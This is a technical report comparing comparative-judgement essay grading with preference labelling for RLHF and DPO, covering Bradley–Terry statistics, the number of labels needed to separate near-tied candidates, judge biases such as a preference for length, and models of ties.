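# Collecting preference data when candidates are nearly tied: lessons from pairwise essay grading

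## Ranking essays and model responses by comparison

Comparative judgement (CJ) is a method of grading in which a judge reads two pieces of work, usually students' essays, and decides which is better instead of giving each a mark. Other judges do the same with other pairs, and a statistical model turns all the decisions into a score for each essay. Companies that build AI language models collect the same kind of decision. They show a person two responses to the same request, ask which is better, and train the model on the answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

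The two practices also share their mathematics. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists educational assessment and the development of large language models among the uses of a single formula, along with wine tasting, college sports and chess. In this report, a *candidate* is either an essay or a model's response, though exam boards use the word for the student. A *judge* is whoever compares two candidates, human or machine, which most AI papers call an *annotator*.

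### A judging session

Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, describe a judging session from start to finish. They drew 564 essays at random from an English geography exam for students of about 17. All the essays answered the same question, whether soft engineering manages river floods better than hard engineering. The researchers removed marks, examiners' comments and anything that could identify a student, and recruited 23 teachers and examiners as judges. Sixteen attended a training day, and the other seven had a telephone briefing of about forty minutes.

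The judges worked from two official statements of what geography teaching is for, without a mark scheme. They were told to pick the essay with "more evidence of a higher level of development" in what matters to the subject. Each judge made 150 decisions over fifteen days, logging in when it suited them, reading the pairs on screen and recording which essay was stronger.

That comes to 3,450 decisions. The 564 essays form 158,766 possible pairs, so the judges saw about 2% of them, and each essay came up roughly twelve times. Comparing such a small share of the pairs is normal. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, give the common rule of thumb as ten comparisons per essay, which means each essay is judged twenty times, since every comparison uses two. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, confirmed that No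 More Marking, the company with the largest CJ platform, asks schools for the same number. The software can pair essays at random or pair those that earlier results suggest are close, as it did in the geography session after the opening rounds.

The software fits a scale to the judges' decisions and reports a quality score and a standard error for each essay. In *Let's stop marking exams*, Pollitt (2004) proposed a scheme for exam boards in which judges also compare some of the new essays with anchors, which are essays from earlier years whose scores the board already has. The anchors link the new scale to the old one, so that grade standards carry over from year to year. The software then requests more comparisons only for essays whose scores lie within one standard error of a grade boundary. Pollitt noted that some essays will be so close to a boundary that settling their grades may take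 more judgements than a board can justify.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Comparing essays cancels out differences in how severely judges mark. A harsh judge and a lenient one will give the same essay different marks, but each applies the same severity to both essays in a pair. In *Paired comparison methods*, Bramley (2007) describes a judge's impression of an essay as the essay's quality, minus the judge's severity, plus a random error. Subtracting one impression from the other removes the severity and leaves the difference in quality plus some noise.

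The noise in these judgements is useful. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that one person who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on different occasions will not always prefer the same one. Such reversals are rare when the specimens are far apart in quality and common when they are close, so the share of judgements that goes each way measures the distance between them. If everyone always agreed, the judgements would show the order of the specimens but not how far apart they were.

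Thurstone took the fluctuations to follow a bell curve. Most people now use a logistic curve instead, which is easier to compute and which, as Hamilton and colleagues note, usually leads to very similar results. Ernst Zermelo had published the logistic version in 1928, for chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it carries their names:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

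Here θ is a candidate's quality score, measured in logits (log-odds units). The chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. If essay A scores 1 logit higher than essay B, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 1/1.368, or 73%. If the gap is 0.1 logits, the chance is 52.5%. Over 200 judgements, the first pair would split about 146 to 54 and the second about 105 to 95. The *margin* is the higher-scoring candidate's chance of winning minus one half, which is 23 percentage points for the first pair and 2.5 for the second. A near-tie is a pair like the second, where judges choose each candidate almost equally often.

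A school that pairs its essays at random will get few near ties. Jones and Davies put the usual standard deviation of CJ scores at about 2.5 logits. If the scores follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen essays are nearly 3 logits apart on average, and at that distance the better essay wins about 94% of the time.

To fit the scale, the software starts from provisional scores and uses the formula to predict how many comparisons each essay should have won. Suppose an essay was compared with four others, and the provisional scores put its chances of winning at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Its predicted total is the sum, 2.5 wins. If it actually won three, its score is too low, so the software raises it. The software adjusts every essay's score this way, repeating the process until predictions and results agree. Two essays that were never compared directly still end up a definite distance apart, because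 comparisons with other essays link them. No finite score fits an essay that won every comparison, so the software needs a small correction to keep it on the scale.

Exam boards in England and Wales began using the method in the 1990s to compare their standards, by asking whether work at a given grade from one board was as good as work at the same grade from another. In 2004 Alastair Pollitt, whom Bramley names as the method's main advocate there, proposed that comparisons replace marking altogether. Bramley's editorial in Research Matters' *Comparative Judgement in educational assessment* (2022) still placed CJ outside the mainstream. The exam board AQA, in its *Comparative Judgement*, calls CJ a useful research tool but says many questions must be answered before AQA would use it for exams.

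Schools have been keener on comparative judgement. No More Marking has used it to assess nearly 3 million pieces of writing since 2017, according to the company's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* It now recommends that language models make 90% of the judgements. Under that setting, each piece is judged twice by humans and eighteen times by AI, according to its *Innovative Assessment for Schools*. The company puts agreement between two human judges at about 85%, and between a human and an AI judge at about 80%.

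### Preference labels in RLHF and DPO

In RLHF, the language model in training, called the policy, takes the place of the students. A developer gives it a prompt and samples two responses, which normally differ because the sampling is partly random. A judge says which is better. Some developers also ask how much better, on a scale of up to eight points, but according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they commonly reduce the answer to a plain win or loss before training.

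The developer next trains a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training adjusts this network so that the Bradley–Terry formula, with the two responses' rewards in place of their quality scores, assigns a high probability to the choices judges made. The developer then lets the policy write new responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as.

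Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model. It computes the gap from the policy itself:

$$\text{gap} = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, π is the probability the policy gives a response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model (usually the policy before this training), and β is a constant the developer sets. The first term is large if training has made y₁ more likely. The developer puts the difference between the two terms into the Bradley–Terry formula and updates the policy directly, so that the preferred response gains probability relative to the other.

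Either way, the developer can then sample new pairs from the improved policy and start again. Many do, Lambert explains, because labels seem to help most when the responses are *on-policy*, meaning that they come from the current model or a closely related one. Human labels tend to arrive in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a small contract, and Meta went through fourteen stages of collection for its Llama 2 models. Comparisons get harder as the policy stops giving bad answers, because both responses in a pair are then likely to be decent. Meta reported that close pairs became more common as training went on.

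### Where the two practices part

Each essay in a CJ session gets its own score, estimated from a dozen or twenty judgements. A response in a preference dataset often appears in only one comparison, which is not enough to place it on a scale. The data are still usable because the reward model scores all responses with the same parameters. A label on one pair also shifts the scores of similar responses, so errors in individual labels can average out over thousands of prompts. A bias that many judges share will not average out, and the shared parameters will spread it to the scores of all responses.

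One exam-board design, which Research Matters calls simplified pairs, comes close to this. Researchers at Cambridge use it when they only need to link the marks on two exams, not grade anyone. Each script ideally appears in just one judgement. This works for much the same reason, since all the judgements provide evidence about the same quantity, the relation between the two mark scales.

Essays and model responses also differ in which items can be compared. The geography essays all answered one question, so any two could be compared, and chains of comparisons linked the whole batch. Model responses are compared only with other responses to the same prompt. With two responses per prompt, each pair is unconnected to every other pair, and annotators never judge whether a good answer about tax law is better than a good poem. Any common scale across prompts comes from the reward model's generalisation.

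Exam boards and model developers also have different goals. For Pollitt, an exam board's job is to put students' performances in order on a standard scale, and every student must get a place in that order, even one whose essay is nearly tied with forty others. A developer, however, can discard a pair of responses. Lambert expects teams to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality, and thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of preference data never reaches a final model. Developers judge labels by whether they improve the policy. Training on the labels also changes the source of the next candidates and can shrink their *spread*, the variance of their true quality, from one batch to the next, whereas judging a batch of essays doesn't change its spread.

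Late in training, a judge may face many pairs on which the votes would split evenly. An even split can have three different causes, and the Bradley–Terry formula treats them alike.

Two essays may differ in text but be equal in overall quality, as when one has the better argument and the other the better evidence. Such a tie can occur even when every judge has a firm preference. Jones and Davies point out that experts value different aspects of an essay, so half a panel may prefer one and half the other.

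The two texts may also be nearly identical. As an example of how noisy preference data can be, Lambert reproduces a pair of responses from test versions of ChatGPT that are very close in content. Two students rarely write the same essay, but a policy that has converged on one way of answering a prompt can easily produce two answers that differ by only a few words.

The remaining possibility is that the candidates differ in a way the judge cannot perceive. For example, one of two long proofs may contain a mistake that the judge does not catch. The gap in true quality is then large, but the margin is close to zero. A CJ scale measures *perceived* quality, so the choice of judge matters. Whitehouse and Pollitt present evidence that judges need to be teaching at the level of the work they judge. A more skilled judge could tell the two proofs apart, though not two copies of the same answer.

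Developers worry about *information collapse*, in which each further preference label provides less information about quality late in training. How useful is a label when the two responses are almost equally good, and what should the people collecting labels do as they become less useful? How much of what schools and exam boards have learned about nearly tied essays still applies when the candidates come from a model in training?

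## What a comparison between near-equals can tell you

Adaptive CJ software selects pairs that are nearly tied because, as Hamilton and Tawn explain, a comparison between items of similar strength yields more information than one between a strong item and a weak one. But a single label from such a pair may be too unreliable to act on. If two responses are 0.1 logits apart, judges pick the worse one 47.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

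Both views are correct: comparing two near-equal candidates is the most efficient way to measure how far apart they are, but the least efficient way to find out which is better. How much effort to put into learning the order depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### Measuring the gap

Fisher information is the standard measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown number. Here the unknown number is the gap, d = θ_A − θ_B, and the observation is one judgement. Let p be A's chance of winning, and let y be 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. The log-likelihood of the result is

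$$\ell(d) = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, p changes with d at the rate p(1−p), so the log-likelihood changes at the rate y − p. This slope measures how hard the result pulls the estimate of the gap up or down. A win for the favourite barely moves the estimate, and an upset moves it a lot. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope:

$$I(d) = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

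The information is 0.25 at an exact tie, 0.222 when the better candidate wins two times in three, 0.1875 when it wins three times in four, and 0.09 when it wins nine times in ten. For a typical random pair of school essays, where the better one wins about 94% of the time, it is 0.056.

A comparison between near-equals gives more information about the gap in quality than a lopsided one, because its result depends more on the exact size of the gap. Widening the gap by 0.1 logits raises the better essay's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points if the pair started level, but by only 0.9 points if that essay was already winning 90% of the time. After n judgements, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n·p(1−p)), where p is the better essay's chance of winning. A hundred judgements of a tied pair give a standard error of 0.2 logits, while a pair that splits nine to one needs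 278 for the same precision. However, an exact tie yields only a third more information than a pair that splits three to one, so comparative judgement software gains little by matching essays very finely.

A label comparing two copies of the same answer also reaches 0.25, even though it measures a gap already known to be zero. The formula also assumes that judges respond to the whole gap. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, multiplies the gap by an attention factor, which is 1 in the ordinary model and 0 for a judge who is guessing. The information in a label shrinks with the square of this factor. If judges pick up only a fifth of the difference between two long proofs, the information in a label is at most 0.01, and the developer needs at least 25 times as many labels as the ordinary model predicts for a tie. Labels depend only on the product of attention and gap, so the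 developer cannot distinguish an even match from a difference that judges overlooked, however many labels they collect.

### Finding the better candidate

Suppose two responses are 0.1 logits apart and a developer collects 100 labels. The standard error is 0.2 logits, twice the gap, so the estimate could easily have the wrong sign. The developer has learned that the responses are close, but not which one is better. With the nine-in-ten pair, 100 labels measure the gap less precisely but still show clearly which response is better.

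To settle the order, the developer needs a standard error well below the gap. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so halving the gap quadruples the labels needed. Near a tie, the margin is about a quarter of the gap, so halving the margin also quadruples the labels needed.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, puts a number on this. Lee imagines a standard significance test of whether the votes depart from an even split. The test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference, and should detect a real difference 90% of the time. That takes about

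$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2}{4 \times \text{margin}^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\text{margin}^2}$$

judgements, where 1.96 and 1.28 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the two error rates.

| Margin | Better candidate wins | Gap in logits | Fisher information per judgement | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 1.10 | 0.188 | 42 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.240 | 263 |
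| 0.05 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.248 | 1,052 |
| 0.025 | 52.5% | 0.10 | 0.249 | 4,208 |

Each judgement in the bottom row carries a third more information than one in the top row, but establishing the order takes a hundred times as many judgements.

A developer who goes with the majority and accepts being right nine times in ten needs fewer judgements, about 0.41/margin², or 164 at a margin of 0.05. Better statistical methods can't reduce this number much. Xing proves that any procedure with the same 90% accuracy needs at least 64 labels for a gap of this size, even with fully attentive judges, and this minimum also quadruples when a small gap halves.

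These counts assume that judgements are independent. Lee calculates that, at a margin of 0.05, a correlation of 0.0001 between judgements raises the number required from 1,051 to 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, no number is enough, because even an unlimited number of judgements would carry no more information than 1/0.001 = 1,000 independent ones. Lee found almost no correlation in the votes of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' responses, but nearly every vote there on a given pair of models concerns a different prompt. A developer who sends the same two responses to a thousand people has less reason to expect such a low correlation, since something in the text may mislead many of them in the same way.

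### Near-ties in Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench

Lee applied the rule to Chatbot Arena and to human judgements from MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts. The candidates are whole models, so each margin is an average over many prompts. Lee kept 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 votes for one model or the other, and 15 pairs from MT-Bench.

| | Arena margin | Judgements needed | MT-Bench margin | Judgements needed |
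|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median pair | 0.321 | 26 | 0.285 | 32 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 73 | 0.187 | 75 |
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 395 | 0.047 | 1,175 |
| Median among pairs at 0.10 or below | 0.072 | 506 | 0.037 | 1,878 |

Most pairs are easy to separate, but a few need very many judgements. Lee states in the introduction that 17.6% of the Arena pairs have margins of 0.10 or less, "implying" at least 500 judgements each. That doesn't follow from Lee's formula, which gives 263 at a margin of 0.10. A requirement of 500 corresponds to a margin of about 0.072, the median of the near-tied group. Since the group has six pairs, about three of them need fewer than 500.

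The tail figures are rough because there are so few pairs. Lee's 95% interval for the tenth-percentile margin in MT-Bench runs from 0.007 to 0.230, so by the formula, anywhere from 50 to more than 50,000 judgements could be needed. MT-Bench has the smaller margin in every row of the table, which makes Lee's claim that curated prompts produce larger margins look doubtful. Prompts do vary less in MT-Bench, though. For the same pairs of models, the variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high in Chatbot Arena.

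Other kinds of output seem to have near-ties too. Lee reports margins of 0.10 or less for 14.2% of comparisons in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of preferences between images, and for 41% of model pairs in BigCodeArena, where people can run the code before voting. But Lee included comparisons with as few as ten judgements. With ten judgements, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, which can make a clear preference look like a near-tie or the reverse.

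Chatbot Arena provides better evidence on whether near-ties persist. Lee estimated each pair's margin from its first 50 votes and compared it with the margin after at least 200. The correlation between the two was 0.93. More votes made the estimates steadier, but every pair that began with a margin below 0.10 remained ambiguous.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can also call a tie, and they do so more often when the models are close. The median tie rate was 11.4% across the well-sampled pairs and 21.1% among those with margins of 0.10 or less. Lee's formula counts only decisive votes, so someone who needs 506 of them has to collect about 640 judgements if 21% are ties.

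Lee recommends planning a collection with a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, a margin of 0.06, which implies that about 731 judgements are needed. But the pilot's standard error is 7 points, so the true margin could be 0.20, which would need only 66 judgements, or the other model could be slightly better. A pilot this small can identify an easy pair, but it isn't precise enough to estimate how many judgements a close pair needs.

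Lee proves that a developer can't save money by concentrating on the most revealing prompts when the difference between two models is the same across all types of prompt. Each judgement contributes evidence of roughly 2 × margin², and the contributions add up, so moving judgements between types with equal margins leaves the total unchanged. The theorem is a worst-case result. The difference could lie in whichever type received too few judgements for its share of the prompts, so the safest plan is to sample every type in proportion to how often it occurs.

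When a few types account for most of the difference, the developer can do better by trying every type briefly, then using the remaining judgements on the types with the largest margins. Lee simulated this two-stage plan on the existing votes. It brought no gain on Chatbot Arena, and on MT-Bench it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%. Lee calls such gains meaningful, but both figures are not far above the 5% false-alarm rate the test would have with identical models. The theorem covers how to divide judgements among prompts when the two models are already chosen, so it doesn't rule out savings in CJ, where the software chooses which essays to compare.

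### What a wrong order costs

A developer who picks the worse of two responses loses the gap between them. If the responses are 0.1 logits apart, a coin toss picks the worse one half the time, so the average loss is 0.05 logits. Following one judgement reduces the error rate to 47.5% and the average loss to 0.0475, an improvement of 0.0025 logits. If the responses are 1 logit apart, one judgement reduces the average loss from 0.5 to 0.27, an improvement of 0.23 logits, or about ninety times as much.

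In general, the first judgement is worth the gap in quality between the two essays times the margin by which the judge beats chance. Near a tie, this is about a quarter of the gap squared. As the gap shrinks, the order becomes harder to establish, but getting it wrong also matters less.

This limits what a developer can lose by stopping early. Suppose the judges are unbiased, and the developer buys 100 judgements per pair and always goes with the majority. If the true gap is 0.02 logits, the majority is wrong 46% of the time, but the average loss is only 0.009 logits. If the gap is 0.5, a wrong majority loses 0.5 logits, but this happens less than 1% of the time. The average loss is largest when the gap is about 0.15, where it reaches 0.034 logits.

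Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a similar result for larger sets. They compare every pair of responses in a set once, with noise that follows the Bradley–Terry model, and rank the responses by their share of wins. Some close neighbours are ranked in the wrong order. But the expected difference in reward between the top-ranked response and the true best tends to zero as the set grows, because a response can overtake a better one only if the two are close. So a developer who wants one good response from many can leave much of the order unknown.

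An exam board often can't ignore a mistake in ranking two nearly equal essays. If the essays are 0.1 logits apart but lie on either side of a grade boundary, ranking them in the wrong order lowers one student's result by a whole grade. A teacher who only wants to know which pupils need help with their writing can ignore the same mistake.

Small losses can also accumulate. If a developer makes ten successive choices between versions of a model, each worth 0.1 logits, the choices are worth one logit in total if the gains add up. A one-logit advantage raises the win rate from 50% to 73%. Choosing by coin toss each time would lose half a logit on average.

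Lee stresses that an inconclusive result is not evidence that two candidates are equal. An even split of 200 votes is still compatible with a margin of 0.07 either way, or a gap of about 0.28 logits. If the developer can accept a loss of that size, 200 votes are enough.

### When bias exceeds the gap

So far we have assumed that judges make only random errors around the true gap. Suppose they also favor longer text by 0.3 logits, and that the better of two responses is 0.1 logits ahead in quality but shorter. The longer response then has a net advantage of 0.2 logits and wins 55% of the time.

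More labels make this worse. A single judge picks the worse response 55% of the time, and the majority of 100 judges picks it about 84% of the time. A developer who follows the table and buys 1,052 labels for a margin of 0.05 has a 90% chance of getting a statistically significant result in favour of the worse response.

The same 0.3-logit bias does much less harm to a pair 1 logit apart. The better response still leads by 0.7 logits and wins 67% of the time instead of 73%. A bias reverses only pairs whose gap is smaller than the bias, so a preference for length that rarely decided comparisons early in training can decide most of them once the policy's responses are close in quality. If judges are also inattentive and respond to only half the gap, the same bias reverses gaps of up to 0.6 logits.

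Xing shows that if each response gets a fixed bonus for something like a familiar format, Bradley–Terry scores still fit the votes perfectly, but they measure quality plus the bonus. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that the scores measure quality alone.

The 0.3-logit figure is only an illustration, but preferences of this kind occur in both fields. For *The effect of manipulating features of examinees scripts on their perceived quality* (2009), Bramley prepared two versions of chemistry exam scripts, with the same total mark and handwriting, and had six experts rank them. In some pairs, one version had blanks where the other had wrong answers. Neither earns any marks, but the scripts with blanks ranked lower on average. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022) puts the effect at about two marks, though it was not statistically significant, and reports that the quality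 of the written English made little difference. It also cites a review of English language exams in which judges may have used blanks as a quick way to tell scripts apart. Such a cue is most tempting to judges when the rest of the work doesn't clearly show which script is better.

*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing language models, warns that users may favour longer, more confident or more conversational answers even when the information is equally good. It also warns that some users may not read both responses carefully, and that a model's speed can affect their votes. Chatbot Arena's operators tried to remove the effects of style statistically. According to LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the ranking of models changed once they controlled for length and formatting, and Arena reports that length was the dominant style factor. But some longer answers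 are better because they contain more, so adjusting for length may also remove some real differences in quality.

Like bias, uneven attention can distort a close ranking, even if the majority of judges is right about every pair. In an example from Xing, response A is better than B, and B is better than C. Judges prefer A to each of the others 52.5% of the time, but they prefer B to C 62% of the time because C's flaw is easy to see next to B. In log-odds, A leads both B and C by 0.1, and B leads C by 0.5. No single scale can reproduce these leads, since A's lead over C would have to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best compromise places A 0.27 logits above C and B 0.33 above C, so B ranks first.

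Xing looked for such inconsistencies in about 15,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. Scores could not account for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance. Uneven attention would explain the excess, but Xing acknowledges that the mixing of different prompts and voters might also explain it.

### Learning from many near-ties at once

By Lee's rule, a pair with a margin of 0.025 needs more than 4,000 judgements. But developers usually buy one label per pair and still train useful reward models, because they don't need to determine which candidate is better in any particular pair.

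Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, each with a pair of responses, one of which checks its arithmetic while the other doesn't. If checking is worth 0.1 logits and each pair gets one label, the response that checks will win about 5,250 times. If checking made no difference, the expected number of wins would be 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so 5,250 is five standard deviations above chance. Together, the labels establish that checking is worthwhile, even though almost half of them are wrong and the developer couldn't defend the order of any one pair.

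A reward model scores every response with the same parameters, so a comparison between two responses can also improve its scores for others. Essay grading that estimates a separate score for each essay lacks this advantage. If a school paired up 10,000 essays and compared each pair once, it would have 5,000 results from which to estimate 10,000 scores.

Pooling also changes which near-ties are useful. Let f be the amount of some feature in a response, such as clarity, and let w be the weight that the reward model gives it. The Fisher information that one label provides about w is

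$$I(w) = p(1-p)\,(f_1 - f_2)^2$$

Two responses can be nearly tied because one is clearer and the other more accurate. Since they differ a lot in both features, the label provides information about how judges weigh clarity against accuracy. Judges are also about equally likely to prefer either of two near-copies, but the features of near-copies barely differ. If the feature difference is a tenth as large, the label carries a hundredth of the information, so of these two kinds of near-tie, only near-copies are almost useless for training a reward model.

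Aouad and colleagues tested how well reward models learn from noisy single labels. They took 1,000 prompts, drew 600 responses to each from a small language model, and split them into 300 disjoint pairs. A much larger reward model replaced human judges. In the noisy version, the researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the labels contradicted the noiseless ones. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels, used each model to pick the best of up to 8,192 new responses, and scored the picks with the large model.

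The picks kept improving as the number of labels increased, even with a third of the labels reversed. The improvement followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels, which grows so slowly that 500 times as many labels raise it by only 40%. The comparisons weren't all near-ties, since a one-third reversal rate corresponds to an average margin of about 0.16.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment with cruder noise. When half the training labels were random, a reward model still scored 0.757 on one standard benchmark and 0.629 on another, a moderate loss. When all of them were random, it learned essentially nothing. Replacing half the labels with random ones halves every margin, so by the 1/margin² rule a developer would need four times as many labels to compensate, which is expensive but possible.

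The random errors in both experiments cancelled out, but a bias that judges share accumulates. Suppose that in each of the 10,000 pairs one response is also longer, that length is unrelated to checking, and that judges have the 0.3-logit bias toward longer responses. The longer response wins about 5,700 times, some 14 standard deviations above an even split. The reward model learns to reward both length and checking, but gives length about three times as much weight. It then applies those weights to responses that no judge has seen, whereas when Bramley's judges marked a script down for its blanks, the error mainly affected that script.

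Collecting more labels of the same kind won't separate a superficial feature from one that matters if both fit the labels equally well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size. Reward models may even exaggerate what judges like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models on responses altered to add features such as jargon or vagueness, and found that the models preferred both considerably more than people did.

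Correcting the reward for one such feature can push the policy towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a reward model with a penalty for length. The responses became shorter but overconfident, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the length penalty, training hadn't changed the model's confidence or accuracy.

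## Which answers to allow judges

Whoever collects judgements also decides what a judge may answer when two candidates look equally good. CJ normally uses forced choice, so the judge has to name a winner. A developer can add a "no difference" button instead, or ask how much better the winner is.

Whether to offer judges a tie button depends mainly on how they choose without one. If judges who see almost no difference still pick the better candidate more than half the time, a tie button loses useful answers. If they do no better than chance, forced choice records random answers as preferences.

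### What judges do when they have to choose

Gill and Bramley (2008), in *How accurate are examiners’ judgments of script quality?*, came close to testing this. They removed the marks from A-level exam scripts and gave experienced examiners pairs whose original marks differed by 2 to 16. The examiners had to name the better script, with no ties allowed, and rate their confidence in the choice. Six History examiners made 413 comparisons, and five Physics examiners made 450. This is how often their choices agreed with the original marks:

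| | Not confident | Fairly confident | Very confident | All choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 48% | 61% | 75% | 66% |
| Physics | 70% | 73% | 88% | 78% |

Physics examiners who said they weren't confident were still right 70% of the time, while unsure History examiners did no better than chance. The History figure is uncertain, though, because each examiner used the lowest confidence rating fewer than twenty times. Examiners also find essays harder to mark consistently, so some of the choices counted as wrong may have been right.

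Confidence was also a poor guide to how close two scripts were. Examiners felt very confident about 24 of the 75 Physics pairs that were two marks apart, and not confident about 22. By Gill and Bramley's coefficients, very confident choices on such pairs were right about 66% of the time, and not confident ones about 70%. At ten marks apart, the figures were 96% and 77%. In Physics, confidence helped distinguish right choices from wrong ones only when the scripts were far apart in marks.

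In *The Complexity of Assessing Student Work Using Comparative Judgment*, Van Daal and colleagues (2017) asked judges to rate how hard each decision felt, from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very hard). Forty-nine judges compared random pairs of Flemish students' essays on two topics, and thirteen art and art history teachers compared pieces from art portfolios. About a fifth of the 4,190 decisions analyzed went against the final ranking.

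When judges' decisions agreed with the ranking, they found closer pairs harder. Perceived difficulty rose by 0.24 to 0.33 standard deviations for each standard deviation the gap narrowed. (The paper quotes 0.25 to 0.52, but those figures are the differences between this slope and the slope for decisions that went against the ranking.) Decisions that went against the ranking felt hard regardless of the gap. A tie button would therefore attract judges who disagree with the panel's ranking as well as judges looking at a close pair, and the data would not distinguish between them.

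*The Complexity of Comparative Judgments in Assessing Argumentative Writing* (2021) repeated this work with an eye tracker, since pupils widen with mental effort. The analysis covered sixteen teachers who each compared ten pairs of essays, with gaps from 0.16 to 1.39 logits. They chose the higher-ranked essay 63% of the time, close to the roughly 67% that the Bradley–Terry model predicts for such gaps. (The counts in the paper imply 190 decisions rather than 160.) When teachers' decisions agreed with the ranking, effort rose by only 0.017 standard deviations for each standard deviation the gap narrowed, which is too little to matter. Teaching experience seemed to matter far more, at 0.67, but pupils also get smaller with age, and the analysis did not adjust for that.

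Judges in the geography session described earlier typed a short note after all but 210 of their 3,519 decisions. Whitehouse (2013) analysed these notes in *Testing the validity of judgements about geography essays*. Judges mentioned difficulty after at most 380 decisions, or 11%. They still gave a reason for their choice in 342 of those cases, for example that one essay tied its analysis more closely to real places. The instructions suggested tossing a coin when a pair was too hard, because an essay's rank depends on many decisions, and one judge reported doing so. Only 36 notes dealt with length and 16 with illegible handwriting. This is weak evidence that length and handwriting didn't affect the choices, because judges may not notice such influences or may prefer not to write them down.

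For an article in Research Matters, Tony Leech and Lucy Chambers watched ten examiners rank packs of four physical education scripts while thinking aloud. The examiners had instructions not to re-mark the scripts, but three did so anyway and added up the marks. Six went back to scripts they had already read, usually to confirm an order or to decide between two scripts.

In a survey afterwards, eight of the physical education judges said they had seen pairs in which each script was better in a different way. To decide, one counted correct answers and added "a bit of gut instinct", another compared answers to the question worth the most marks, and another gave each script a grade such as high B or low B. Some sociology judges used the long essays at the end of the paper as a tiebreaker. Forced choices on close pairs may therefore reflect the tiebreaker more than overall quality. If judges share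 a tiebreaker, such as length, it biases the data, and collecting more labels makes that bias worse.

Some judges also slow down. Walland (2022), in *Judges' views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering*, asked fifteen English examiners about judging 100 pairs each. Some read essays several times or went back to marking criteria before they could decide, while one often decided after a paragraph or two. In the geography session, Whitehouse and Pollitt measured a median of 133 seconds per decision, but judges' medians ranged from 53 to 492 seconds. Slower judges tended to agree less with the others (a correlation of 0.60 between time and inconsistency). These times are for judges, not pairs, so they don't show how much time a tie button would save on close pairs.

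### Two models of ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for a tie. Two extensions from around 1970, both still in use, add one in different ways.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper supposed that a judge perceives the gap with some random error and calls a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold. Writing d for the true gap, θ_A − θ_B, their model is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\kappa e^{-d}}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{1}{1+\kappa e^{d}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B)$$

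The threshold is the logarithm of κ. If κ is 1, the threshold is zero, ties vanish and the Bradley–Terry model returns.

Roger Davidson instead treated the tie as a third competitor, whose strength depends on the average quality of the two candidates:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}$$

Take a tie parameter ν of 0.5. At a gap of 0, the denominator is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so ties make up 0.5/2.5, or 20% of answers. At a gap of 1 logit it is 1.65 + 0.61 + 0.5 = 2.76, which gives 18%. At 3 logits it is 5.20, which gives 10%. A Rao–Kupper model with κ = 1.5 also starts at 20%, but its ties disappear faster:

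| Gap in logits | Ties, Davidson (ν = 0.5) | Ties, Rao–Kupper (κ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 18% | 16% |
| 3 | 10% | 4% |

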